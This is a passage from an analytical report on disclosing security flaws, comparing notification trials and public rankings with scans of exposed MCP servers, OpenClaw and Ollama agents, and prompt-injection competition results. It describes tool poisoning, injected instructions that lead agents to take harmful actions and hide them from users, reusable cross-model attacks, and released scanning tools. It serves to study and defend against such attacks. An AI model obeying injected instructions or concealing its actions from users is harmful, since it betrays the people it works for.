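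### Newer campaigns

Finding the right person to warn has become harder since European privacy law led domain registers to hide owners' email addresses. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a campaign that instead sent warnings through intermediaries about a flaw that let outsiders change the records that direct visitors to a website. After the warnings, 54 percent of the affected name servers and 98 percent of the affected domains were safe. This implies that the repaired servers handled most of the domains, so a few large operators could protect many owners. These rates include any repairs that would have happened without the campaign.

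*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) includes a control group. Criminals had planted PDF files on other people's servers to lure visitors to harmful pages, and the researchers notified 1,545 contacts. About 29.6 percent of the files in the notified group disappeared, compared with 6.1 percent in the control group. Like the phishing pages on public blacklists, these files were evidence that somebody had already misused the server, which is harder to dismiss than a warning about possible misuse.

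Sending notices through hosting companies is not always reliable. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that most providers it studied considered their own infrastructure safe from problems on customers' sites, and many did not monitor closely for abuse or require repairs. It proposes, among other measures, a shared contact database so that research teams don't each have to search for the same people.

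An official programme had more success with water utilities. Censys found hundreds of control panels for water systems on the internet, including 40 that anyone with a browser could operate. It gave the findings to the US Environmental Protection Agency and to the vendor whose software all the panels used. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that operators had secured 24 percent of the systems within nine days and 58 percent a few weeks later, and that by May 2025 fewer than 6 percent remained exposed. There was no control group, and exposure of industrial systems has also fallen in Europe, for reasons that Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) leaves open. Censys also sells this kind of scanning. Still, securing 24 percent in nine days is fast for equipment of this kind, and few campaigns have had help from both a government agency and a single vendor.

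The trials with printed counts for both groups compare as follows.

| Trial and problem | Fixed without a notice | Fixed with a notice | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues, Heartbleed (contacts that fixed any machine) | 26.8% | 39.5% | 47% | 12.7 points |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016, WordPress | 23.3% | 25.8% | 11% | 2.5 points |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016, unknown flaws | 2.2% | 12.6% | 481% | 10.4 points |
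| Stock and colleagues, 2018, exposed code | 13.0% | 24.1% | 86% | 11.1 points |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018, WordPress | 14.2% | 16.5% | 16% | 2.3 points |
| Maass and colleagues, unlawful setting | 9.2% | 56.6% | 515% | 47.4 points |
| *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, planted files | 6.1% | 29.6% | 388% | 23.5 points |

These results can replace one of the guesses in the invented survey of MCP servers, where 30 of the 300 operators of open servers set a password if nobody tells them anything. If private emails added the 12.7 percentage points of the Heartbleed trial, 68 operators would act and 232 servers would stay open. Attackers, who find the weakness themselves with probability *q*, would break into 116*q* servers on average, compared with 135*q* without the emails. The notices reduce harm whatever *q* is, because they give attackers no new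 information.

That makes publication harder to justify. If 180 operators acted, publishing the named rates would lead to 60 break-ins, so it does better than private notices only when *q* is above 0.52, compared with 0.44 for doing better than silence. If publication, like the notices, prompted only 68 operators to act, it would lead to 116 break-ins and could never do better than the notices. The assumption of 180 looks optimistic, since only Maass's trial achieved a gain of that size. Notices may also do worse for real MCP servers, because many move or disappear before anyone can identify their operators.

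### Ranking organisations by the spam they send

Criminals often send spam through computers they have taken over, so a company whose network sends a lot of it probably has poor security. A University of Texas project, described in its grant summary on Grantome, used spam to test whether publicity improves security in general. From 2011, the project's website ranked organisations by the spam that a blocklist had traced to their networks. The rankings named individual organisations, including hospitals (UT Austin, *Ranking Seeks to Protect Internet Users from Data Theft*, 2011).

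Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison*, studied 1,718 networks in eight countries. They published rankings for some countries and used similar countries for comparison. Spam from the ranked networks fell by about 16 percent relative to networks in the comparison countries.

The effective sample is closer to four pairs of countries than to hundreds of networks, because anything else that changed spam in one country, such as the police shutting down a large group of infected computers, would affect hundreds of networks at once. By chance alone, the ranked country would do better in all four pairs one time in 16. The design also could not show whether organisations responded because they cared about their reputation or simply because they learned they had a problem.

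Organisations also compared themselves with the worst offender. The more spam the top-ranked network sent, the less likely others were to reduce their own. A table of rates for named agent products could have the same effect. If 60 percent of product A's servers are open, the vendor of a product at 25 percent may think it is doing well. Publishing a target, such as 5 percent, next to the rates might help, though these experiments did not test that.

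He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, randomly assigned 7,919 American organisations to three groups, which removes the problem with countries. One group received private reports comparing their spam with that of others in their industry, another received the same reports and had their results made public, and a control group received nothing. The significant reduction was among publicly reported organisations that sent large amounts of spam at the start. Since the private reports carried the same information, this suggests that reputation, rather than awareness, drove the reduction. But an effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect across the whole sample, because with enough subgroups one of them will usually improve by chance.

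Andrew Whinston, who worked on both experiments, wants the US government to fund an institution to monitor companies' security and name the worst performers, according to *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* from the McCombs School of Business. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues used the method in Asia and added phishing website hosting to the index.

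### Why spam is a safer thing to publish

A spam ranking gives an attacker little useful information. It shows that some machines in a hospital's network are infected, but not which machines, how the intruder got in or whether that way in is still open. The intruder who sends the spam may have closed it to keep rivals out. The data also come from blocklists that many companies already use to filter mail.

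A vulnerability rate measures weaknesses that attackers could exploit in future, so most of the weak servers may still be open to attack. A high spam ranking carries some risk too, because it is some evidence that an organisation defends itself badly, but an attacker would still have to find the flaw.

The spam experiments therefore tested the benefit of publicity in a setting where most of its potential harm was absent. The 16 percent fall in spam is some evidence that organisations respond when others can see how they perform. It is not an estimate of the net benefit of publishing named rates, because attackers would respond to those as well.

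### Scores for phone makers

Scores for Android phone makers are a closer match to named rates. Google writes most of the system, but phone makers must adapt and deliver each security fix, and buyers have no easy way to tell which makers do so. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) used data from about 20,400 phones to score the makers out of ten. A maker could earn up to four points for the share of its phones free of known critical flaws, three for the share running its latest version of Android, and three for having few flaws that it had not yet fixed on any phone.

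On average, 87.7 percent of the phones had at least one of 11 critical flaws, and Android as a whole scored 2.87. Google's Nexus phones scored 5.17, and LG had the highest score among other makers, 3.97. The scores gave buyers a reason to prefer some phones over others. They were of little use to attackers, since anyone can read the version number on a phone and look up its flaws.

It is unclear whether the scores changed anything. In August 2015, two months before the scores were published, Google, Samsung and LG promised monthly security updates after researchers revealed a serious flaw called Stagefright. Any later improvement could be due to Stagefright, Google's pressure on its partners or the scores. Every large maker received a score, so there was no control group.

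### Who responds to what

Private notices work best on operators who are already trying to fix a problem but have missed something, such as the network staff in the Heartbleed trial. They also work on people with the skill to make the repair and on owners who face a penalty for doing nothing. A supplier or hosting company that controls many systems is worth more effort than any of these, if it can be persuaded to act, because its repair reaches customers who would never have opened a notice themselves.

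Publicity seems to prompt action from organisations that have a reputation to lose and compare badly with their peers, such as the large spammers in the American experiment. The most popular websites patched Heartbleed within two days, before any researcher wrote to them. News of attacks may also reach smaller operators, though it is more alarming than data on how common a vulnerability is. Bitsight's *Thousands of Exposed Fuel Gauges Just Left the Internet* reports that the number of fuel-tank gauges exposed online in the United States fell by 56 percent between January and June, after reports that attackers were targeting them there. The number elsewhere fell by 26 percent. Changing addresses can make such devices seem to disappear, but Bitsight checked the fall against a similar group of devices and considers it real.

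Neither private notices nor public rankings do much for a website that nobody maintains, a device that its owner cannot patch, or a server whose misuse harms other people but not its owner. A vendor can sometimes protect such systems with an automatic update, and a hosting company or internet provider can disconnect them. Publishing the address of an abandoned MCP server would mainly inform attackers, since no operator is left to read it.

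## Scans of deployed AI agents and their tool servers

In 2026, researchers published two large surveys of real MCP servers, similar to the invented survey used as an example so far. Both found many servers with weak protection or none. Their headline rates differ widely, mainly because they counted different things and reached different servers.

### How the two scans worked

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers then checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

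Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 used a fixed key or token. The remaining 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. The team tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. Its reports to vendors led to nine CVE numbers, the public identifiers for individual vulnerabilities.

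Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, collected candidate servers from eleven sources, including Shodan, FOFA, Censys, public code and directories where developers list their MCP servers. A program called Petrel sent the candidates an opening message, and four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. A second program, Corvus, then tested 414 of them, partly by reading what each server declared about itself and partly by calling its tools. After checking the serious results by hand, Padilla filed 68 security advisories (notices describing a flaw and its remedy). At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were under a 90-day embargo.

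### One definition makes the servers look worse, another better

Padilla's headline figure is that 91.8 percent of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Comparing it directly with Zhou's 40.55 percent would exaggerate how much security worsened between May and July, because Padilla counts a server with a long secret key and no OAuth as a failure and Zhou doesn't. By Padilla's measure, Zhou's rate is 69.55 percent, because 5,545 of the 7,973 servers had either no authentication or only a key.

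In one of the four runs, Padilla also recorded how many servers let anyone call their tools without a credential. This is the closest equivalent to Zhou's 40.55 percent.

| Share of servers with | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% (5,545 of 7,973) | 91.8% (380 of 414) |
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% (3,233 of 7,973) | 22.8% (106 of 464) |

The servers in Padilla's study look worse in the first row and better in the second, so the two studies don't differ simply because one found less secure servers overall.

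Sample selection could explain the whole gap in the first row. Petrel excluded any server that answered its opening message with an authentication error, as servers that follow MCP's OAuth rules may well do. Padilla also states that the tests covered only servers reachable without authentication. The sample therefore left out many servers that would have lowered the rate. If Zhou's team had excluded 80 percent of its OAuth servers in this way and kept all the others, its rate would have risen from 69.55 to 91.8 percent.

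The same exclusion should have raised Padilla's figure in the second row too, so the low 22.8 percent needs another explanation. Some servers list their tools without a key but require one to call a tool. Padilla's count excludes these servers, while Zhou's may include some. The sources also differ. Developers who advertise a server in a directory expect strangers to find it, and may be more likely to protect it than someone who has forgotten a test machine.

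Duplicates also affect the rates. Zhou's team counted every combination of address and port as a server, and found that 387 of the 1,118 it examined closely were redundant. Censys found 12,520 MCP services in April 2026, and 42.6 percent of them had exactly the same tools as at least one other. One family had 319 regional copies, so if a single operator set them all up, its decision about passwords would be counted 319 times.

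Some open servers are not worth attacking. Zhou's team examined a random sample of them and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, with names, telephone numbers and addresses. Censys did not try to run any of the tools it listed and warns that some may not work. It suspects that one group of servers advertising a company's production passwords and keys are decoys.

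Padilla's most alarming figure is 687 tools that run commands on the server's machine and require no authentication. Censys had already reported the same number in April, but for services offering "system control" in a population about 20 times as large. The match may be a coincidence, but nobody should rely on Padilla's figure until someone has checked it against the raw data.

Errors in published rates matter more to defenders than to attackers, who can check each server themselves. A company that reads that 91.8 percent of servers lack OAuth might spend months replacing keys that work well instead of fixing its real problem, a forgotten server with no key.

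### From 7,973 servers to 119

Zhou's finding that every tested server had a flaw applies to a small and unusual group.

| Stage of selection | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertise dynamic client registration | 1,118 |
| Remain after removing duplicates, servers that needed no login and servers that responded abnormally | 692 |
| Could be tested | 119 |

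Dynamic client registration lets a new program sign itself up with a server without a person approving it. The researchers chose servers with this feature because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. But the most common flaw is in the feature itself. Of the 119 servers, 114 let an unknown program register without restricting where the result of a user's login may be sent.

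A server without dynamic registration cannot have this flaw. Even if all 1,118 servers that advertised the feature had the flaw, they would make up only 14 percent of the 7,973. Among all the OAuth servers, 46 percent advertised dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,118 for having the feature, yet they cite its presence on all of them as a sign that developers choose it by default.

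The last step probably removed some of the better-protected servers. Of the 573 that the team could not test, 316 belonged to businesses that restricted access, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 did not actually support registration. The restricted servers may still have flawed logins, but fewer people can reach them.

Finding a flaw on every server is also less remarkable given how common flaws are among ordinary OAuth providers. Zhou's team cites a 2022 study by Philippaerts and colleagues, who tested 100 of these providers and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP servers look worse on one protection, a check that stops a thief from using a stolen login code. An attacker could weaken or skip the check on 68 percent of the 119 servers, compared with 43 percent of the ordinary providers that supported it. This comparison is more useful to defenders than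 the 100 percent rate because it identifies a setting that many MCP developers get wrong.

### Flaws in published code

Other researchers have studied the code and directory entries of MCP servers without contacting live machines. This lets them cover many more servers, but they cannot see whether anyone runs the code or protects it with a password.

Zhou and colleagues report that Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of 1,899 servers. Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection that hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. Li and Gao examined 67,057 directory entries and found that a substantial portion were at risk of server hijacking. Padilla notes that Li and Gao matched patterns in the entries and never contacted a live server.

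In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser measured how often such automated findings are real. They had an AI agent search about 19,000 MCP code repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass removed obvious mistakes and left just over 15,000. Another AI agent then checked a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438, which the researchers reviewed by hand. Only 93 were exploitable, or 4.1 percent of the sample. Many of the rejected reports ignored context, such as those warning that an attacker could change a database through a tool built to change it.

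Oliveira and Fiser then estimated that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories contain an exploitable flaw, but they multiplied the number of repositories by a rate that applies to reported flaws. Multiplying the 15,000 reports by that rate, 4.1 percent, gives about 610 flaws, probably in fewer than 610 repositories, since one repository can have several. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the second agent threw out. Oliveira and Fiser also chose not to count missing authentication as a vulnerability, so their rate leaves out the problem that Zhou's team measured.

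Scanners miss real flaws as well as reporting false ones. *After the Party* (2026) studied add-ons for OpenClaw, the agent called Clawdbot when Fogel and Cohen set up their decoy. Measured against a reference review, the scanners caught between 21.67 and 61.06 percent of the cases they should have, and a majority vote among them did not solve the problem. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, also describe the reliability of MCP scanners as unclear.

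Errors of this size matter most when rates are published with product names. Suppose two products each have harmful code in 10 percent of their add-ons. If a researcher checks one product with the weakest of those scanners and the other with the best, the published rates will be about 2 and 6 percent, even without false alarms. Buyers would avoid a product that is no worse than its rival. A fair comparison requires using the same scanner for every product and checking that it works equally well on each.

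### Servers that disappear

Padilla's third run confirmed 464 servers on 21 July. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6 percent) no longer answered as MCP servers. Padilla attributes this to many being temporary, such as automated test runs and programs on developers' laptops.

Part of this churn may come from the scanner. The number of confirmed servers jumped from 140 to 464 in three days and fell to 296 in the next three, while the number of candidates rose steadily from 3,485 to 4,110. The number of MCP servers did not triple in three days, so Petrel must have confirmed a larger share of them in some runs than in others. Some of the 193 may have been running when Petrel failed to reach them.

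The most dangerous servers were less likely to vanish. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical, nine (22 percent) vanished, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43 percent). If servers came and went independently, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. Padilla suggests that people keep these servers running because they depend on them for real work.

A server that disappears has not necessarily been repaired, because its developer may have closed the laptop it ran on or moved the same code to a new address. Padilla is inconsistent about this, describing the nine critical servers as "remediated or decommissioned" in the introduction but acknowledging in the results section that disappearance alone does not confirm a repair.

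A server found in a scan may be gone a week later, which makes a list of servers less useful to both attackers and defenders. But the list would stay useful longer for the critical servers, where a break-in would do the most damage. Researchers who want to warn operators therefore have a reason to contact those running critical servers first, and to scan again before contacting the rest.

Ollama model servers are a similar mix of temporary and lasting systems. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with Censys that recorded 175,108 exposed hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36 percent appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. Almost half of the hosts advertised the ability to call tools, which makes them close to agents.

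The count of 175,000 hosts over 293 days is much higher than a count from a single day. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. About 10,600 remained after Censys removed likely decoys, and about 1,500 of those answered at least one of two test questions. A headline could therefore use 175,000 or 1,500 to describe much the same problem. The longer count may also include some machines more than once, because home internet connections change address from time to time.

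The highest estimate of exposed Ollama servers, about 300,000, came from the security company Cyera in May 2026, when it announced that strangers could read parts of a server's memory, including secret keys. That figure counts servers that outsiders could reach, some of which had presumably installed the fix. NewMaxx (2026) reports that the fix had been available since 25 February but that the release notes did not mark it as a security update. For ten weeks, many operators had no reason to hurry to install it, while attackers could study it.

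### Counting exposed OpenClaw agents

Counts of OpenClaw instances can depend heavily on the search used. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted them early on by the titles of the agent's control pages. The security rating company SecurityScorecard published several counts, which appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). CyberDesserts also searched Censys's data for a more detailed fingerprint of the software. In a Claw Times interview, Etay Maor of Cato Networks looked up the then-current number in Censys.

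| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, by page title |
| February | More than 40,000 in one report, 135,000 in another | SecurityScorecard's own scans |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Maor's live search of Censys |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts' search of Censys, by software fingerprint |

The last two rows use the same company's data from about the same time, yet one figure is almost eight times the other. A broader search could account for most of the difference. CyberDesserts warns that two methods used on the same day can give results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

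These figures don't measure how many agents a stranger could take over. Censys noted that most of the instances it saw in January still required a token. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats the figure of 500,000 and adds that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of them, about 3 percent, through known flaws. That count covers only one route of attack.

### Whether exposure fell after publication

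If publishing these counts prompts operators to act, later scans should find fewer exposed systems. We can't tell from the counts for OpenClaw whether exposure rose or fell. CyberDesserts believes it fell because operators acted after heavy press coverage, but the apparent 53 percent drop in six weeks comes from comparing SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 in February with Censys's 63,070 in March. Censys's own count almost tripled after January, although its two searches were different.

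CyberDesserts makes the better point that even a real fall in the count could leave agents open to attack. An operator can remove an agent from the count by closing the port that outsiders use to reach it. This blocks direct connections, but the agent keeps all its permissions and still reads messages that may contain a prompt injection.

The clearest repeat scan comes from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. Its *MCP Security* reported 492 MCP servers with neither authentication nor encryption, and its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* later found that the number had almost tripled. Saleme's *May 2026* (2026) dates the two counts to July 2025 and April 2026 and gives the second as 1,467. In December 2025, the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

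TrendAI's warning evidently did not stop the number from growing, but it may still have helped. MCP was spreading quickly, and if the total number of servers grew fivefold over those nine months, the exposed share would have fallen by about 40 percent. TrendAI's counts also cover only a small part of the problem. In the month it counted 1,467 servers, Censys listed 12,520 services that revealed what they offered without requiring a login. Censys's total passed 21,000 by 6 May, but its scanner had started only on 24 April and was still finding servers that already existed.

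Raw totals therefore cannot show whether publication works. A better test would follow the same servers and record how many start requiring a password, ideally with a comparison group, as the trials of private notices did. Padilla's third and fourth runs had 271 servers in common, but only the third recorded missing credentials, so the published totals do not show whether any operator added a password.

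### What each team published

Zhou and colleagues published aggregate rates for each type of flaw and masked the names of the servers in their examples. The masking is weak because they describe what each product does and give CVE numbers for several of the flaws, and a public CVE entry normally names the affected product. They had told the vendors before publishing, so the main risk is to customers whose vendor had not finished the repair.

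Censys went further by publishing the names of common MCP products and linking its categories to live searches of its data, which return individual machines. Censys's customers could already run such searches, but the links save readers from having to design them. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard, refreshed every 15 minutes, that the company built to show defenders the scale of OpenClaw's exposure.

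Padilla kept the identities of affected servers private until disclosure, and the three products named as examples all had fixes. But Padilla also released Petrel and Corvus as open-source programs. Petrel can rebuild an instance list, and Corvus comes close to an attack collection because it sends live servers the inputs that reveal a flaw.

This weakens the embargo on the other 49 advisories. An attacker could download the programs, repeat the scan and perhaps find some of the same flaws before the maintainers fixed them. That would take some skill, because Corvus raises false alarms that Padilla had to remove by hand. Nobody has yet measured how many it raises. The release also helps defenders, because an operator can run Corvus on a private server and a directory could test new entries before listing them. Culp's objection to tools that nobody can restrict to legitimate administrators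 applies here. Padilla could have kept most of the benefit by holding back the modules that found the 49 flaws until the embargoes ended.

Padilla planned to publish a batch of the embargoed advisories in October 2026, but it is unclear whether they appeared. Early on, some maintainers fixed the flaw within 24 hours, while others did not reply for weeks. Most were individual developers, and many had no address for security reports. Some had abandoned their code while copies of it were still running on the internet. When an embargo ends, the flaws in those copies become public without a patch.

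## Success rates and attack collections from tests on AI agents

To measure how often an agent obeys injected instructions, researchers attack agents in simulated settings and count the attempts that succeed. A scan can find a server without a password, but it cannot measure this. The tests produce an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make an agent break its rules, and a collection of attacks that work. Researchers can publish either without the other.

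### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran for a month in spring 2025. It included both prompt injections and direct attacks, in which the agent's own user tries to persuade it to break its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that allowed only prompt injections.

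| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Each scenario in the 2026 competition gave the agent an ordinary task and the participant a harmful goal. For example, the agent might be looking for urgent emails while the participant tried to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline. The participant chose from models whose names the organisers had disguised, wrote text to be inserted at one place in the material the agent would read, and saw how the agent responded. Participants who thought an attempt had worked could submit it for judging. In most scenarios, a program then checked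 whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. The attempt had to pass both checks.

Dziemian and colleagues divided the number of successful attacks on each model by the total number of attempts against it. The rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

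The success rate depends heavily on the denominator. In 2026, participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and dividing successes by submissions instead of attempts would raise the overall rate from 3.2 to 12.8 percent. For 2025, Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7 percent, but dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4 percent. They probably divided by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Comparing their 12.7 percent with the 3.2 percent for 2026 would make agents seem to have become four times as safe, although the ratio of successes to attempts hardly changed. Even that ratio cannot measure progress, because the models and tasks differed and only the 2026 participants had to hide the attack from the user.

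Automated judges also make mistakes. In one 2025 scenario, participants had to make an agent speak French against its instructions, and one passed by having it repeat a single word that French shares with English. Zou and colleagues found several such cases in a sample of the submissions but did not estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were false.

### From success rates to agents at risk

An attack success rate is very different from the share of deployed systems that are vulnerable. In a 2025 test, participants got all 22 models to break their rules in every scenario they faced, but only about 3 percent of attempts succeeded. The success rate is more useful to customers because it indicates how much effort an attack takes.

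But that effort depends on the test conditions. Participants in 2026 could read the agent's conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to find out or guess. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the separate filters that many products use to catch attacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how often a single-turn attack would succeed.

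The rates may understate how often a skilled attacker would succeed. The average includes beginners' failed attempts, whereas a criminal can practise first and use only the attacks that work. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, 2.5 percent worked on Claude Opus 4.5, five times the success rate against that model in the competition, and 53 percent worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

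The harm also depends on what the agents are allowed to do and how many an attacker targets. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker who sent one message to each of 100,000 agents would take control of 500 on average.

### Why a rate needs a number of attempts

An attacker who wants to break into one particular agent can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

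1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 1 percent, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 63 percent chance in 100 attempts. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this agent resists 99 percent of attacks, even though an attacker who keeps trying would probably get in.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong for large numbers of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often Gray Swan's strongest attacks succeeded against that model in a separate test.

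| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent | Success rate that Gray Swan measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap probably exists mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent is immune in half of its tasks, and each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time in the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts on each task would succeed at least once in only 43 percent of tasks, and no number of attempts could raise that above 50 percent. In the 2026 competition, participants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

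Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. A real target may learn too. An operator who notices three strange emails can block the fourth, but nobody does this in a simulated test. The formula is still a useful warning about small success rates, but estimating the real risk from repeated attacks requires running the repeated attempts and publishing the results.

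### What the laboratories print

With each major model, AI companies publish a system card reporting how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing, and describes the model as Anthropic's most robust so far on an outside benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on prompt injection, and the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) indicate that the card for Mythos 5.1's successor, Mythos 5.2, does too.

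The rates that the two companies reported during 2026 come from very different tests.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, up to 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 1 attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
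| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2.87 percent for GPT-6 Sol is 100 percent minus the 97.13 percent of attacks that failed, as reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

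The 2.0 percent for Opus 5 allows the attacker 15 attempts, while OpenAI's 2.87 percent for GPT-6 Sol seems to be an average for single attempts. If OpenAI's attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 of them would succeed at least once 35 percent of the time. The attacks may also differ in strength, so a customer cannot conclude from these figures that the models are about equally safe or that Opus 5 is far safer.

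OpenAI generated its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find them. Anthropic reports that people are consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. A low success rate for an automated attacker may therefore be less reassuring than the same rate for experienced people, though GPT-Red may be better than the systems Anthropic had in mind.

Even if the 129 web browsing scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that Opus 5 will face, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. They are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them and attackers will look for something it left out.

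Customers can make two fairer comparisons. They can compare one company's successive models, which usually face similar tests. The fall in attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5 therefore probably reflects some real improvement. They can also compare companies on an outside test that treats every vendor alike. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists May 2026 results for five companies' models on one such test, from 10.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 27.2 percent.

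Either comparison goes out of date quickly. OpenAI reported the GPT-6 Sol figures on 7 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers that model's successor, followed on 17 November. The rates also describe models rather than the agents customers buy, and an agent's filters and permissions can matter more than a difference of a few percentage points between models.

Publishing these rates probably gives attackers little help, because they can send the same message to agents built on any model and so have less need to know in advance which one is weakest. A poor score on a shared test also puts the same commercial pressure on a vendor as other published rates that name the vendor. But vendors choose what goes into their own cards, which is another reason to prefer an outside test.

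### Attacks that work on several models

The case for releasing working attacks depends heavily on how many products each attack would endanger. In both competitions, attacks on the most resistant models were the most widely effective. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks, including 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 also worked on every other model, at rates of 44 to 81 percent. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1 percent worked on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64 percent worked on other, more vulnerable models.

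Coordinated disclosure with a single vendor therefore works poorly for such attacks. If Anthropic had received the 44 attacks privately and trained its next model to resist them, publishing them afterwards would still have exposed the customers of every other vendor. An embargo would have to last until every affected vendor had acted, and some might never manage it.

A collection could also help attackers with tasks that nobody had tested. The 2026 researchers found one family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In 2025, one reusable attack worked in 58 percent of the scenarios on one of Google's smaller models. An attacker with a reusable attack like these would need to change only a few words for each new target. Checking which attacks still work is also cheap. Zou and colleagues spent only about $1,000 on model use to test theirs across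 many models.

Attackers might not have found these attacks on their own. One participant contributed all 63 attacks in the large family, even though more than 450 others were competing for the same prizes. This suggests that people rediscover the best attacks less often than they seem to rediscover flaws in code. However, the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, so another participant might have had the same idea but worded it differently, which would have put those attacks outside the family.

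### What the competitions released

Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and the scoring program, but not the attacks, so that researchers can test their own attacks. They gave each participating laboratory all the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights. Only the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and US CAISI, received the full set. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested against the private benchmark.

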